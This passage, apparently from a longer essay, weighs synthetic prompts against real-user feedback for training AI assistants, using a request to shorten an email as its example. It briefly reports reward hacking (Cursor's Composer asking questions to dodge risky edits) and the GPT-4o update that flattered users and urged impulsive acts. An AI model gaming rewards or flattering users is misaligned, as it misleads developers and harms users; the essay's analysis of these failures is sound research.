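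If they are right, Lewis's rules are not enough, because the rules pair sentences with meanings, and a shape in the sand is not a sentence until somebody uses it as one. If a prompt generator has no intentions, its "Make this email shorter" would only resemble a request and would have no meaning for a judge to find.

The critic Toril Moi objects that anyone who can read immediately recognizes the words in the sand as words, and wonders how a reader could turn them back into mere marks. The legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover, who want free-speech protection for the output of computers, hold that a message gets its meaning from whoever receives it. *Against Theory, now with bots!* answers that a walker who reads the marks as a poem has already assumed an author, and that a reader's experience can't determine what marks mean. That is a fair reply to Moi, because her objection mainly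 shows that people who can read find it hard not to see the marks as words.

A trainer can accept all of this, because the trainer doesn't need to know what the generator meant. Bunz (2026) argues in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things* that the way language models calculate meaning differs fundamentally from human language, even when the two look alike on the surface. But even if that difference disappeared and the generator had intentions, it would intend to write a plausible training prompt. It would have no email to send and no use for a shorter one, much as a novelist who writes a letter from one character to another isn't waiting for a reply.

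The wave poem is therefore a good argument that a synthetic prompt has no correct reading to be found in its origins, but it doesn't count against the idea that people who send the same words mean something by them. The critic Stanley Fish, who came to side with Knapp and Michaels, wrote that anyone who learns that erosion carved the word "help" into a rock will lose all interest in interpreting it. A developer who knows that a model wrote the prompt still has good reason to interpret it, because real users will later send the same words.

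### Guessing at an author's intention

Philosophers of art have a theory that fits this situation better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* defines hypothetical intentionalism as the view that a work means whatever its appropriate audience would best hypothesize that the author intended, given the public evidence. The rival view, actual intentionalism, ties meaning to what the author really intended, and it comes in three strengths:

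- In the absolute version, a work means whatever its author intended.
- In the extreme version, the author's intention picks one of the meanings that convention allows, and if it fits none of them the work is meaningless.
- In the moderate version, convention and perhaps context fix the meaning when the author's intention doesn't fit.

Under the absolute and extreme versions, a synthetic prompt would have no meaning. Under the moderate version, it might have a conventional meaning, though that version's defenders were thinking of texts whose authors failed to say what they meant, not texts without authors.

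William Tolhurst proposed an early form of hypothetical intentionalism in 1979. He asked which intention a member of the intended audience would be most justified in attributing to the author. The philosopher of art Jerrold Levinson (not the linguist of the same surname) developed the idea. In Chu's summary of Levinson's version, meaning is appropriate readers' best projection of the author's most probable intentions, based on the text's historical context.

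The reasonable-requester standard needs a view of this kind and something like Lewis's account of how words get their literal meaning. The judge is the audience, the prompt and any earlier messages are the public evidence, and the author is an imagined person who sent those words.

But Levinson developed his theory for literature, which he distinguished from ordinary communication, where what the speaker actually meant matters most. A real user's request is ordinary communication. If a user asks for a shorter email and then says they wanted a light trim, it would be absurd for the assistant to insist that the best hypothesis was that they wanted three sentences. The theory suits a synthetic prompt better because there is no sender to contradict the hypothesis.

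Another objection becomes more serious when no one sent the request. Reicher argues in *Actualist Meaning Objectivism* that hypothetical intentionalism may be acceptable as a definition of what an utterance means, but that it does not explain what determines this meaning. A novel's audience is at least forming a hypothesis about a real person who intended something, whereas a synthetic prompt has no such person for the hypothesis to be right or wrong about. The best repair is to make the hypothesis about the people who really do send such requests, because it then becomes a factual claim about a population, which developers can test.

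Stecker (2010), in *The Hypothetical Intentionalist's Dilemma*, defends Stephen Davies's complaint that Levinson's theory is equivalent to a value-maximizing view, on which the right reading of a work is the one that makes it most valuable. An AI judge could develop a similar habit of choosing whichever reading of the request makes the answer in front of it look best. For example, given an elegant one-line summary, it may decide that the sender wanted one line. Developers can guard against this by making the judge commit to a reading before it sees any answers.

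### How short is "shorter"?

The conventional meaning of "Make this email shorter" is definite. The new email must be shorter than the old one. If the original has 200 words, a 199-word version and a one-word version both comply. Stephen Levinson's default interpretations would probably exclude both, since neither is a typical way to shorten an email, but they would still allow a light trim, a three-sentence version or a one-line summary.

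This problem differs from the one about Phil, Stanley and Liz, where "him" can refer to either of two people and the hearer has to pick one. "Shorter" has a single meaning that covers all three versions of the email, so a judge who knew every rule of English would still not know how much to cut.

Lepore and Stone deny that metaphors communicate any definite message. When Vincent van Gogh said that conscience is man's compass, he might have meant that people should follow their consciences, or that they will get lost if they don't, and he could not reasonably have expected everyone to settle on the same paraphrase. In another review of their book, the philosopher Harris replies that literal speech is full of the same looseness. Someone who says "everyone is here" means everyone in some group, and there are often several equally good ways to draw its boundary. If that were enough to prevent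 communication, most ordinary talk would not communicate anything either.

Harris concludes that people can be misunderstood even when what they communicate is fuzzy, since van Gogh certainly didn't mean that the earth's magnetic field powers our consciences. Similarly, a person can ask for a shorter email without meaning an exact length, and an assistant that returns a longer one has misunderstood them. A judge can therefore fail some answers, but training also requires the judge to rank the remaining three, so it must estimate what the sender probably wanted.

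### Estimating the likeliest intent

The rational speech act model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, gives a mathematical form to Grice's idea that hearers work back from words to intentions. The hearer considers each intent a speaker might have, asks how likely someone with that intent would be to choose these words, and weights the answer by how common the intent is:

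P(intent | words) ∝ P(intent) × P(words | intent)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The hearer works out the right-hand side for each intent and divides by the total, so the results add up to 100%. P(intent) is the prior, the share of people who have that intent before anyone types anything. P(words | intent) is the chance that someone with that intent would use those words.

The full model derives this chance by assuming that the speaker wants to be informative without unnecessary effort. Someone who wants a one-line summary can easily add "in one line", which rules out the other versions, so they are fairly unlikely to say only "shorter". Someone who wants a light trim may feel less need to add anything.

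Suppose the chance of typing "Make this email shorter" is 0.55 for people who want a light trim, 0.25 for those who want three sentences and 0.20 for those who want one line. These invented figures add up to 1, but they don't have to, because each describes a different group of people. If all three intents are equally common, the priors cancel out, and a light trim is the most likely intent behind the request, at 55%.

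Now suppose the users mostly paste their emails into a team chat, so 10% want a light trim, 30% want three sentences and 60% want one line. Out of 1,000 such people, 100 want a light trim, and 55 of those type these words. The same calculation gives 75 people who want three sentences and 120 who want one line. Of the 250 people who type the request, 48% want one line, which is now the most common preference.

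| What the person wants | Chance of typing these words | Result with equal priors | Prior among team-chat users | Number per 1,000 who type the words | Result among team-chat users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light trim | 0.55 | 55% | 10% | 55 | 22% |
| Three sentences | 0.25 | 25% | 30% | 75 | 30% |
| One-line summary | 0.20 | 20% | 60% | 120 | 48% |

The request is the same in both cases, and so is the way people with each intent express themselves. Changing only the assumed population makes the least likely reading the most likely. Fewer than half of the people who typed the request meant it that way, however, so choosing which answer to reward is a further problem.

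The words are evidence for a light trim over a one-line summary, because a person who wants a trim is 2.75 times as likely to type them (0.55 divided by 0.20). The trim therefore remains the more likely of the two unless people who want one line outnumber those who want a trim by more than 2.75 to 1. Among the team-chat users, the ratio is 6 to 1, so the one-line summary is more likely.

Even with equal priors, which may seem to avoid assuming a population, the result depends on how somebody divides up the intents as well as on the words. Suppose a developer lists three kinds of one-line summary, for a team chat, a text message and a subject line, and gives all five intents the same prior. If the chance of typing "shorter" is still 0.20 for each kind of summary, one-line summaries now total 43%, the light trim falls to 39% and three sentences to 18%. The leading interpretation has changed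 again, although nobody has learned anything about users or their words.

Context can do more than the choice of words to correct for a wrong prior. Take a population in which 60% want a light trim, 30% want three sentences and only 10% want one line. Given only the request, the probability that the user wants one line is about 5%. Now suppose the user mentioned a team chat earlier, and people who want one line are 30 times as likely as the others to do this, however they word the request. The probability rises to 60%. This is a numerical version of Grice's example of the pump at the fire, and it is a reason for developers to have their generators write some of the surrounding conversation. If a prompt contains only the email and the four-word request, the judge's verdict depends on an assumed mix of senders, even if its instructions never mention one.

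## The argument for relying on real users instead

A developer with real users doesn't have to guess what mix of people would send "Make this email shorter". The people who send it know what they want, and many of them show it by complaining, rewording the request or using the reply. Some researchers and companies therefore train on these reactions.

### What only the requester can see

The person who made a request can notice faults in the answer that others would miss. Suppose the 200-word email mentions that the side entrance is locked, and the three-sentence version leaves this out. The sender knows that the recipient always uses that entrance, so the sender notices the omission. A judge applying the reasonable-requester standard would miss it, because nothing in the prompt shows that the detail matters.

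An invented requester can miss details that matter to a real one. Developers can have a model play the user and object to answers, as NVIDIA did with GLM-5, but that model has no actual recipient to consider. Its objections come from what it has learned about users in general. If it wrongly assumes that people who want a shorter email don't care about such details, the AI judge may well assume the same, and no real user will correct them.

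In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues make this argument from their experience training Composer, Cursor's coding model, largely in simulated programming environments. They find the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it, and argue that models that imitate users unavoidably introduce errors. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, make a similar complaint about human raters at Meta. Standard training assumes that paid annotators who follow guidelines can stand in for users, whose goals and circumstances are often different.

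On this view, synthetic prompts suit tasks whose answers a program can check, because no one has to ask what a user wanted. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. In one type of task, a model removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. Even so, Cursor warns that synthetic tasks on this scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended. No program can test whether a shortened email is what the sender wanted, so developers need the sender's reaction instead.

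But the sender's reaction comes after the assistant has answered, and the next person to type the same words will have a different email and recipient. What past users wanted is only evidence of what future users will want. Real users can replace a developer's assumptions about who sends a request, but the assistant still needs a default for its first reply.

### Learning from complaints

Much of the public research uses two collections of conversations. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs, while the people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were mostly trying out and comparing chatbots. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort the complaints in both into four kinds, which for the email might look like this:

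- rewording the request ("Cut this down to the main points");
- pointing out a problem without a correction ("That's not what I wanted");
- pointing out a problem with a correction ("One line, please");
- asking for something missing ("What happened to the date?").

Automatically finding the messages that contain feedback is hard. Liu and colleagues labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and had GPT-4o-mini do the same. With their improved instructions, the model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. So training on logs often starts with an AI's interpretation of what a user meant, which is the kind of judgment that real users were supposed to replace.

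Once a developer has found users' complaints, the replies that drew them can serve as the worse half of preference pairs. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 88,920 WildChat conversations that GPT-4 had labeled for user satisfaction. Users were dissatisfied in about 12% of them and satisfied in about 5%. In another 491, a dissatisfied user became satisfied after the assistant revised its reply, and Wang and colleagues trained the model on these first. They then paired each reply that had drawn a complaint with a new one from the model in training, which they treated as the better answer. The model wrote it after seeing the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve. After a round of direct preference optimization, the updated model wrote new answers for the next round.

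DRIFT uses real users' complaints to keep the two answers in each training pair different. When a model writes both answers, they grow more alike as it improves, so it learns less from comparing them. With DRIFT, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test made of difficult requests from real users, and its win rate on another test, AlpacaEval 2, rose from 38% to 47%. A 14-billion-parameter model went from 55.1 to 58.4 on WildBench and from 37% to 49% on AlpacaEval 2.

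However, no user saw the new answers, so nobody confirmed that they fixed the problem. Two results also suggest that what the users wrote mattered little. The gains were nearly as large when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaints. DRIFT also worked about as well on UltraFeedback, a collection where GPT-4, not users, scored the answers. With UltraFeedback, the larger model reached 59.3 on WildBench, slightly more than with real complaints, while the smaller one did slightly worse. Users helped mainly by identifying bad replies, and GPT-4's scores were about as useful for that.

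Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, make more direct use of what the user wrote. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers yes but adds that water is wet, and the user objects. Their method shows the model this objection and measures how it changes the probability of each word in the original reply:

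signal for a word = log [ P(word | conversation and next message) / P(word | conversation) ]

If adding the objection to the model's context lowers a word's probability from 0.6 to 0.15, the signal is the natural logarithm of 0.25, or about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely. If the objection doesn't change a word's probability, the signal is zero. The method needs no reward model or separate judge, but it works only as well as the model interprets the objection.

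Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations containing about 50,000 replies with a follow-up. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and it improved slightly on every other test. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard prompts, mostly maths and coding.

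A third approach, described in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026), uses a model to turn a user's replies into written rules for a better answer, ignoring small talk and new questions. For example, "One line, please" might become "Summarize the email in one line". A model then revises the original answer to follow the rules. Developers can read such a rule and discard it if it seems too personal, which they can't easily do with a change in word probabilities.

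### Hearts, saved edits and mouse movements

Users also react without writing anything. People who use Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, but they do so for only about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, and they raised the share of replies with hearts in the data to 10% so that the model had enough to learn from. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts that ten versions of the chatbot later received.

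Han and colleagues then used the predicted hearts as a third reward alongside helpfulness and safety. In live tests, a version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the original, and one with three times that weight received 28% more. Both versions did somewhat worse on safety, and the one with the larger weight also had a larger drop in helpfulness. The chatbot became noticeably bubblier. When they pushed the training too far, it started closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often leave a heart as they say goodbye.

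Cursor relies on behavior that is closer to the user's purpose. It releases a version of Composer, observes how people respond, and can have a retrained version ready about five hours later. Jackson and colleagues report that in a live comparison, 2.28% more of Composer's edits stayed in users' code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence than a heart, because the user has to keep working with it. For the email, the equivalent would be the user sending the short version unchanged.

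Composer also learned to exploit this reward. It wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. In terms of the earlier rule for when an assistant should ask, the reward had counted the user's effort in answering as zero, which made asking better than guessing whenever the guess might be wrong.

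Mouse movements provide evidence even when the user never clicks. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept data from 59 of them. The workers picked topics they wanted to learn about, asked at least three questions on each and rated the answers, often choosing between two shown side by side. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

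A reward model given only the text predicted the workers' choices 55% of the time, barely better than chance. One that used the recordings reached 64%, or 63% without the eye data. People tended to spend longer on the answer they liked and to read more of it, and they had to move the mouse to scroll through long answers.

Chang and colleagues then trained eight small models on these predictions, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the results from 1 to 10. Training on the text-based predictions raised the average score by 0.12, and training on the mouse-based ones raised it by 0.35. Adding the eye data cut the gain to 0.19, probably because that data was noisy. The workers' own stated choices produced a gain of 0.11, but that comparison is not quite fair because the predictions, unlike the stated choices, came with a level of confidence that the training method could use.

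These workers did type their own questions, but they were paid to ask them and had no email to send. The method also needs somebody to read every answer it scores, whereas Meta's reward model can score answers that no user has seen.

### When complaints made the models worse

Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether the content of a complaint helps. They collected requests whose first answer had drawn a complaint, and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each, one from the request alone and one from the request and the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new answers to the original requests. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions that people wrote for testing, and on 500 of the longer requests in WildBench.

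| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, request alone | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request alone | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons but hurt in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna even fell below its original score of 26.0. This is a problem for the argument for relying on real users, because real users wrote the WildBench questions.

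Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench may be too hard for this kind of training to help. Their other explanation is that WildBench requests tend to be clear and detailed, and a model that has learned to look for unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. If someone asks for a shorter email and later adds "One line, please", this training teaches the model to write one line in response to the first message. This is the same mistake as grading an assistant against a persona it can't see. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the scoring instead. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they argue that users supply information that AI judges miss.

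The results do not rule out every use of complaints. DRIFT improved WildBench scores using complaints from the same source, but it used them mainly to mark bad replies, and the models were newer. Complaints seem more reliable as evidence that an answer failed than as a guide to what the first answer should have been.

### Silence, privacy and products without users

According to Wang and colleagues, only 1 to 3% of users give explicit feedback, and those who do often have extreme opinions. Supporters reply that ordinary conversation contains much more feedback. Liu and colleagues labeled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages. But when a user leaves after one reply, researchers can't tell from the log whether the user was satisfied or gave up.

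More data doesn't help if some users complain more readily than others. Suppose again that 50 out of 100 users want three sentences, 30 want a light trim and 20 want one line, and that the assistant always writes three sentences. Half of those who want one line ask it to cut more. Only a tenth of those who want a light trim ask for a longer version, because the rest trim their original themselves. The log then contains ten requests for a shorter version and three for a longer one, and a developer who trained on it would make the default shorter, even though more users wanted it longer. Developers could avoid this by asking a small random sample of users what they wanted. They can't ask everyone all the time, because frequent requests for feedback can make users less satisfied, as Chang and colleagues note.

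Privacy is harder to solve. Liu and colleagues warn that training on conversations could leak private information, and Chang and colleagues worry that companies will track mouse or eye movements without consent. WildChat's users agreed to share their logs, but people who agree to this may not be typical. Companies can also filter what they collect, as OpenAI says it does to reduce personal information in its training data. Emails are difficult even when the user consents, because the people mentioned in them have not. A synthetic email about invented people largely avoids this problem.

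A new product has no users to learn from, but developers can use logs from an older one. Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildChat replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and users' complaints about those replies still improved newer models from other developers. The more a product differs from earlier ones, the less their logs help. Logs from a chatbot that drafts emails contain little about what people want from an assistant that sends them before the user can ask for another version.

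### The GPT-4o update that users liked

The most serious objection is that people may approve of answers that are bad for them. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it completed the release by the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version.

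The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably added to the flattery because it can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI had tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

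According to a post in the newsletter Interconnects, flattery probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This challenges the central premise of the case for real users, that the requester is the best judge. In the InstructGPT work, a labeler who had never met the customer had less reason to reward an answer for praising the customer's business plan.

Defenders of real-user signals can reply that a thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer, not whether it gave them what they came for. OpenAI makes a similar point in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, where it blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It is harder to use flattery to improve measures such as whether an edit stays in the code. But for many questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether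 to leave a partner, nobody has a comparable measure, and the user may not know for years whether the advice was good.

OpenAI's later changes relied more on its own judgment of what a good answer is. The company promised to test for flattery before each release, to block a launch over behavior problems even when live tests look good, and to give more weight to its expert testers. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and comment on them. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback, without giving details, and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

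The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three days later, is more specific. OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for flattery, using conversations that resembled real ones, and made that score part of the reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the flattery score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, flattery was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones. In October, the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described work with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

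OpenAI still uses signals from real users. The part of GPT-5 that chooses between a faster and a slower model learns from when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. But for flattery, the company now applies its own standard over what users seem to like.

Even if feedback were honest and well measured, developers would still have to decide whom to satisfy, because a single reward pushes the assistant towards one version for everybody. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement that no single default could suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. It promised a choice of personalities and more ways for users to adjust the model's behavior.

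## The argument for a range of plausible requesters

OpenAI has conceded that no single default could suit everyone, and that applies even to a request as small as "Make this email shorter". The argument for aiming at a range of plausible requesters is that the answer most of them would pick isn't always the one that serves the group best.

### Three rules for choosing an answer

Suppose, as in the earlier calculation with equal priors, that 55% of the people who type the request want a light trim, 25% want three sentences and 20% want one line. The developer also needs to know how useful each answer is to each kind of person, from 0 for useless to 1 for exactly what they wanted. The values below are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Everyone can tolerate three sentences, while each of the other versions is useless to someone.

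| Answer | To those who want a light trim (55%) | To those who want three sentences (25%) | To those who want one line (20%) | Average value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light trim | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Three sentences | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| One-line summary | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

Write P(i) for the share of people with intent i, and V(a, i) for the value of answer a to them. A developer could then use any of these rules:

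- Likeliest intent: find the i with the highest P(i), then choose the a with the highest V(a, i).
- Expected value: choose the a with the highest total of P(i) × V(a, i) over all the intents.
- Worst case: choose the a whose lowest V(a, i) is highest.

The likeliest-intent rule is the simplest form of the single-requester target. The assistant writes a light trim because more people want that than anything else, but the result is useless to 20 out of every 100 people.

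The expected-value rule is the distributional target. The three-sentence version scores 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.68, against 0.625 for the light trim, so the assistant writes three sentences even though only a quarter of the senders would have picked it. Out of 100 senders, 55 lose 0.4 each compared with the light trim, a total loss of 22, but 25 gain 0.7 each and 20 gain 0.5 each, a total gain of 27.5.

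The worst-case rule also picks the three-sentence version, because nobody values it below 0.5. The rule ignores probabilities, so it would give the same answer if 99 people in 100 wanted a light trim. Its result also depends heavily on which intents the developer counts as plausible, since one unusual sender can determine it. *MaxMin-RLHF* applies a similar idea to groups of people instead of intents, training a model for whichever group it serves worst. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists it among several methods for handling diverse preferences.

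A distributional target doesn't require the assistant to vary its answers to match the mix of senders. Always writing three sentences is better than writing a light trim 55% of the time, three sentences 25% and one line 20%. With that mix, many people would get a version meant for somebody else, and the average value would be only 0.57.

The likeliest-intent and expected-value rules often agree, such as when one intent is common enough. With these values, the expected-value rule also leads to the light trim once about 60% of senders want one, if the rest divide as before. The two rules also agree when a wrong answer is worth nothing, as with the two people called Alex, because an answer's expected value is then the probability of its intent. All three rules agree when one answer is best for everybody, as with most maths problems. The rules lead to different answers when no intent dominates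 and a compromise is worth something to most people, which is common in writing and advice.

### Asking, guessing and correcting

The assistant can also ask "How short?" before it writes anything. The user then gets the right version, worth 1, but has the trouble of answering. If that trouble reduces the value by 0.2, asking is worth 0.80, which is better than the three-sentence version, but if it reduces the value by 0.35, asking is worth 0.65, which is worse. The two options are equal when the reduction is 0.32.

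The limit is different under the other rules. A developer whose alternative to asking is the light trim should accept questions with a penalty of up to 0.375, since the trim does worse on average than three sentences. Under the worst-case rule, the assistant should ask as long as the penalty is below 0.5. Questions are therefore less necessary when a good compromise is available and more necessary when the developer is cautious.

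These figures assume that the user can't correct the first answer, but in a chat they can. Suppose having to ask for a correction lowers a user's satisfaction by 0.35, as much as having to answer a question does, and everyone who would gain from a correction asks for one. If the assistant starts with a light trim, 55 people in 100 are satisfied at once and the other 45 end up with 0.65 each, for an average of 0.84. If it starts with three sentences, only 25 are satisfied at once, and the average is 0.74. The light trim has the higher average until a correction lowers satisfaction by about 0.72. When users can get what they want in the end, the average depends mainly on how few of them have to write back, which favors the most likely intent.

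This is a significant point for the single-requester side, and developers of chat assistants should take it seriously. But it depends on people correcting the assistant, and many leave without saying anything. It also fails for an assistant that sends the email itself. A judge that scores a single reply to a synthetic prompt in effect treats that reply as final, which suits an assistant that sends emails itself better than a chat assistant.

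OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells the assistant to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Usually it should attempt the task and say what further information would help. The examples fit the arithmetic fairly well:

- Asked for popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume Rochester, New York, and invite a correction. A wrong guess costs the user one more message.
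- Asked to help with a Valentine's card for a husband, it should ask about tone and memories. A generic card is a compromise that is worth little to anyone.
- Asked who is on the roster of the Giants, it should ask which team, unless it already knows that the user supports one of them.
- Told by a developer to translate code and output only the code, it should guess where the program will run. Nobody may be there to answer a question.

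In another example, a user wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show a list first and to archive the promotions rather than delete them. Archiving fits the worst-case rule because a user who wanted the emails deleted loses little, and a user who would have regretted deleting them can get them back.

### What ordinary preference training rewards

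Developers may be using one of these rules without having chosen it. A reward model trained on preference pairs gives an answer the same score no matter who asked. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents when people want different things. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects which answer a person prefers but is missing from the reward model's input. A requester's intent is hidden context whenever it isn't in the prompt.

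They proved that the reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer wins a comparison with another answer. The term comes from elections, where a candidate gets points for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

This happens because the reward model gives each answer a single number, so it generally can't reproduce the result of every pairing. At the best fit, it matches each answer's average win rate instead. Under the standard formula, an answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance of beating any given rival, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

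Suppose a randomly chosen sender of the email makes each comparison and picks the answer worth more to them. Senders who want a light trim rank it first of the three answers, and all other senders rank it last. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against the light trim | Against three sentences | Against one line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light trim | | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
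| Three sentences | 0.45 | | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| One-line summary | 0.45 | 0.20 | | 0.65 |

The three-sentence version gets the highest reward because it has the highest total. If all the pairs come up equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.84 for the three-sentence version, 0.63 for the light trim and 0 for the one-line version. Those rewards imply that the three-sentence version beats the light trim 55% of the time, although a majority of senders preferred the light trim.

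If the random senders are replaced with an AI judge that always sides with the majority, the light trim earns the highest reward. It wins both of its pairings and scores 2, while three sentences scores 1 and one line scores 0. The training formula and the possible senders are the same in both cases. A judge that always grades by the most reasonable reading therefore trains the assistant towards the most likely intent, even if the developers wanted a balance.

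*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats the Borda result as a defect. In its example, three of five people like blue best, then red, then green. The other two like red best, then green, then blue. Red gets 7 points and blue gets 6, so training would favor red even though most people like blue best. If one option beats every rival by a majority, a maximal lottery, the voting method in the title, always selects it. It would select blue here and the light trim for the email.

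Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the people who lose out mind. The 20 people for whom a light trim is useless don't affect the result under the majority rule, but they do indirectly under the Borda count, because they help three sentences beat one line by a wide margin. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says this preference for broadly acceptable options may be part of why trained models can feel like "the safe average". Developers might otherwise attribute that entirely to safety training.

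The Borda count has an odder weakness: the winner depends on which other options are in the comparison. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that adding similar options can also change the winner. With the senders in the table, the light trim beats the three-sentence version by 55 to 45 if nobody writes one-line summaries. The three-sentence version comes out ahead only if one-line summaries make up more than a sixth of the answers that judges see. The model in training usually writes those answers, so its habits affect which version earns the higher reward, even though what people want hasn't changed.

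### Why comparisons don't give expected value

In the email example, the Borda count and the expected-value rule both favor three sentences, partly by luck. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case where the two rules differ. A company trains an assistant for students applying to college and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 students out of 100 each lose 0.1 when the assistant mentions the grant, and the other 20 each gain 1. Mentioning it gains 12 overall but loses the comparison by 80 votes to 20.

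More data won't fix this, because a comparison records which answer someone preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only these comparisons can always recover the order of expected values, even with unlimited data. In the email example, suppose people who want a light trim value the three-sentence version at 0.1 instead of 0.6. They still rank the three answers in the same order, so every label stays the same. But the expected value of three sentences falls to about 0.41, and the light trim becomes the better choice by a wide margin.

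The Borda count tends to favor compromises, but *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case where it misses a very good one. One of three strategies has the highest total value across all prompts but is never the best on any single prompt. It gets 3 Borda points and the winner gets 4, so ordinary training would pass it over.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two orders match if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer. This might be roughly true of raters who are merely tired or careless, but it isn't true of the email, because the light trim divides people much more than the three-sentence version does.

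*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) puts a limit on the damage. It supposes that people sometimes choose the answer they value less, and do so more often when the two are close. The limit is on distortion, the factor by which the best possible average value can exceed that of the Borda winner:

distortion ≤ [ (β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) ]²

Here β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If β is 1, they choose a perfect answer over a useless one 73% of the time, and the best answer can be at most 1.17 times as good as the Borda winner. If β is 5, they choose the perfect answer more than 99% of the time, but the limit rises to about 6.4. More reliable choices give a weaker guarantee because they reveal less about how much better one answer is than another. When a person would choose each of two answers about half the time, that near-even split shows that the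 difference in value is small. An AI judge that gives the same verdict every time doesn't provide this information.

Scores avoid much of the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if people rate each answer by its value to them, and the developer fits the reward model to those ratings by least squares, the model learns the average rating, which is the expected value. For synthetic prompts, a developer could have an AI judge list the plausible intents, score the answer separately for each, and take the weighted average. This would extend their result to requests that nobody made, but it depends on the judge's scores being meaningful. Separate scores for each intent are still easier to get from an AI judge than from real users, since each user has only one intent to report.

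This procedure also makes hidden personas less of a problem, because no single intent decides the score.

### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect disagreement when developers have only comparisons. Their method, distributional preference learning, replaces the single reward for an answer with a range of possible rewards and their probabilities. In the simpler version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a spread σ, and the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

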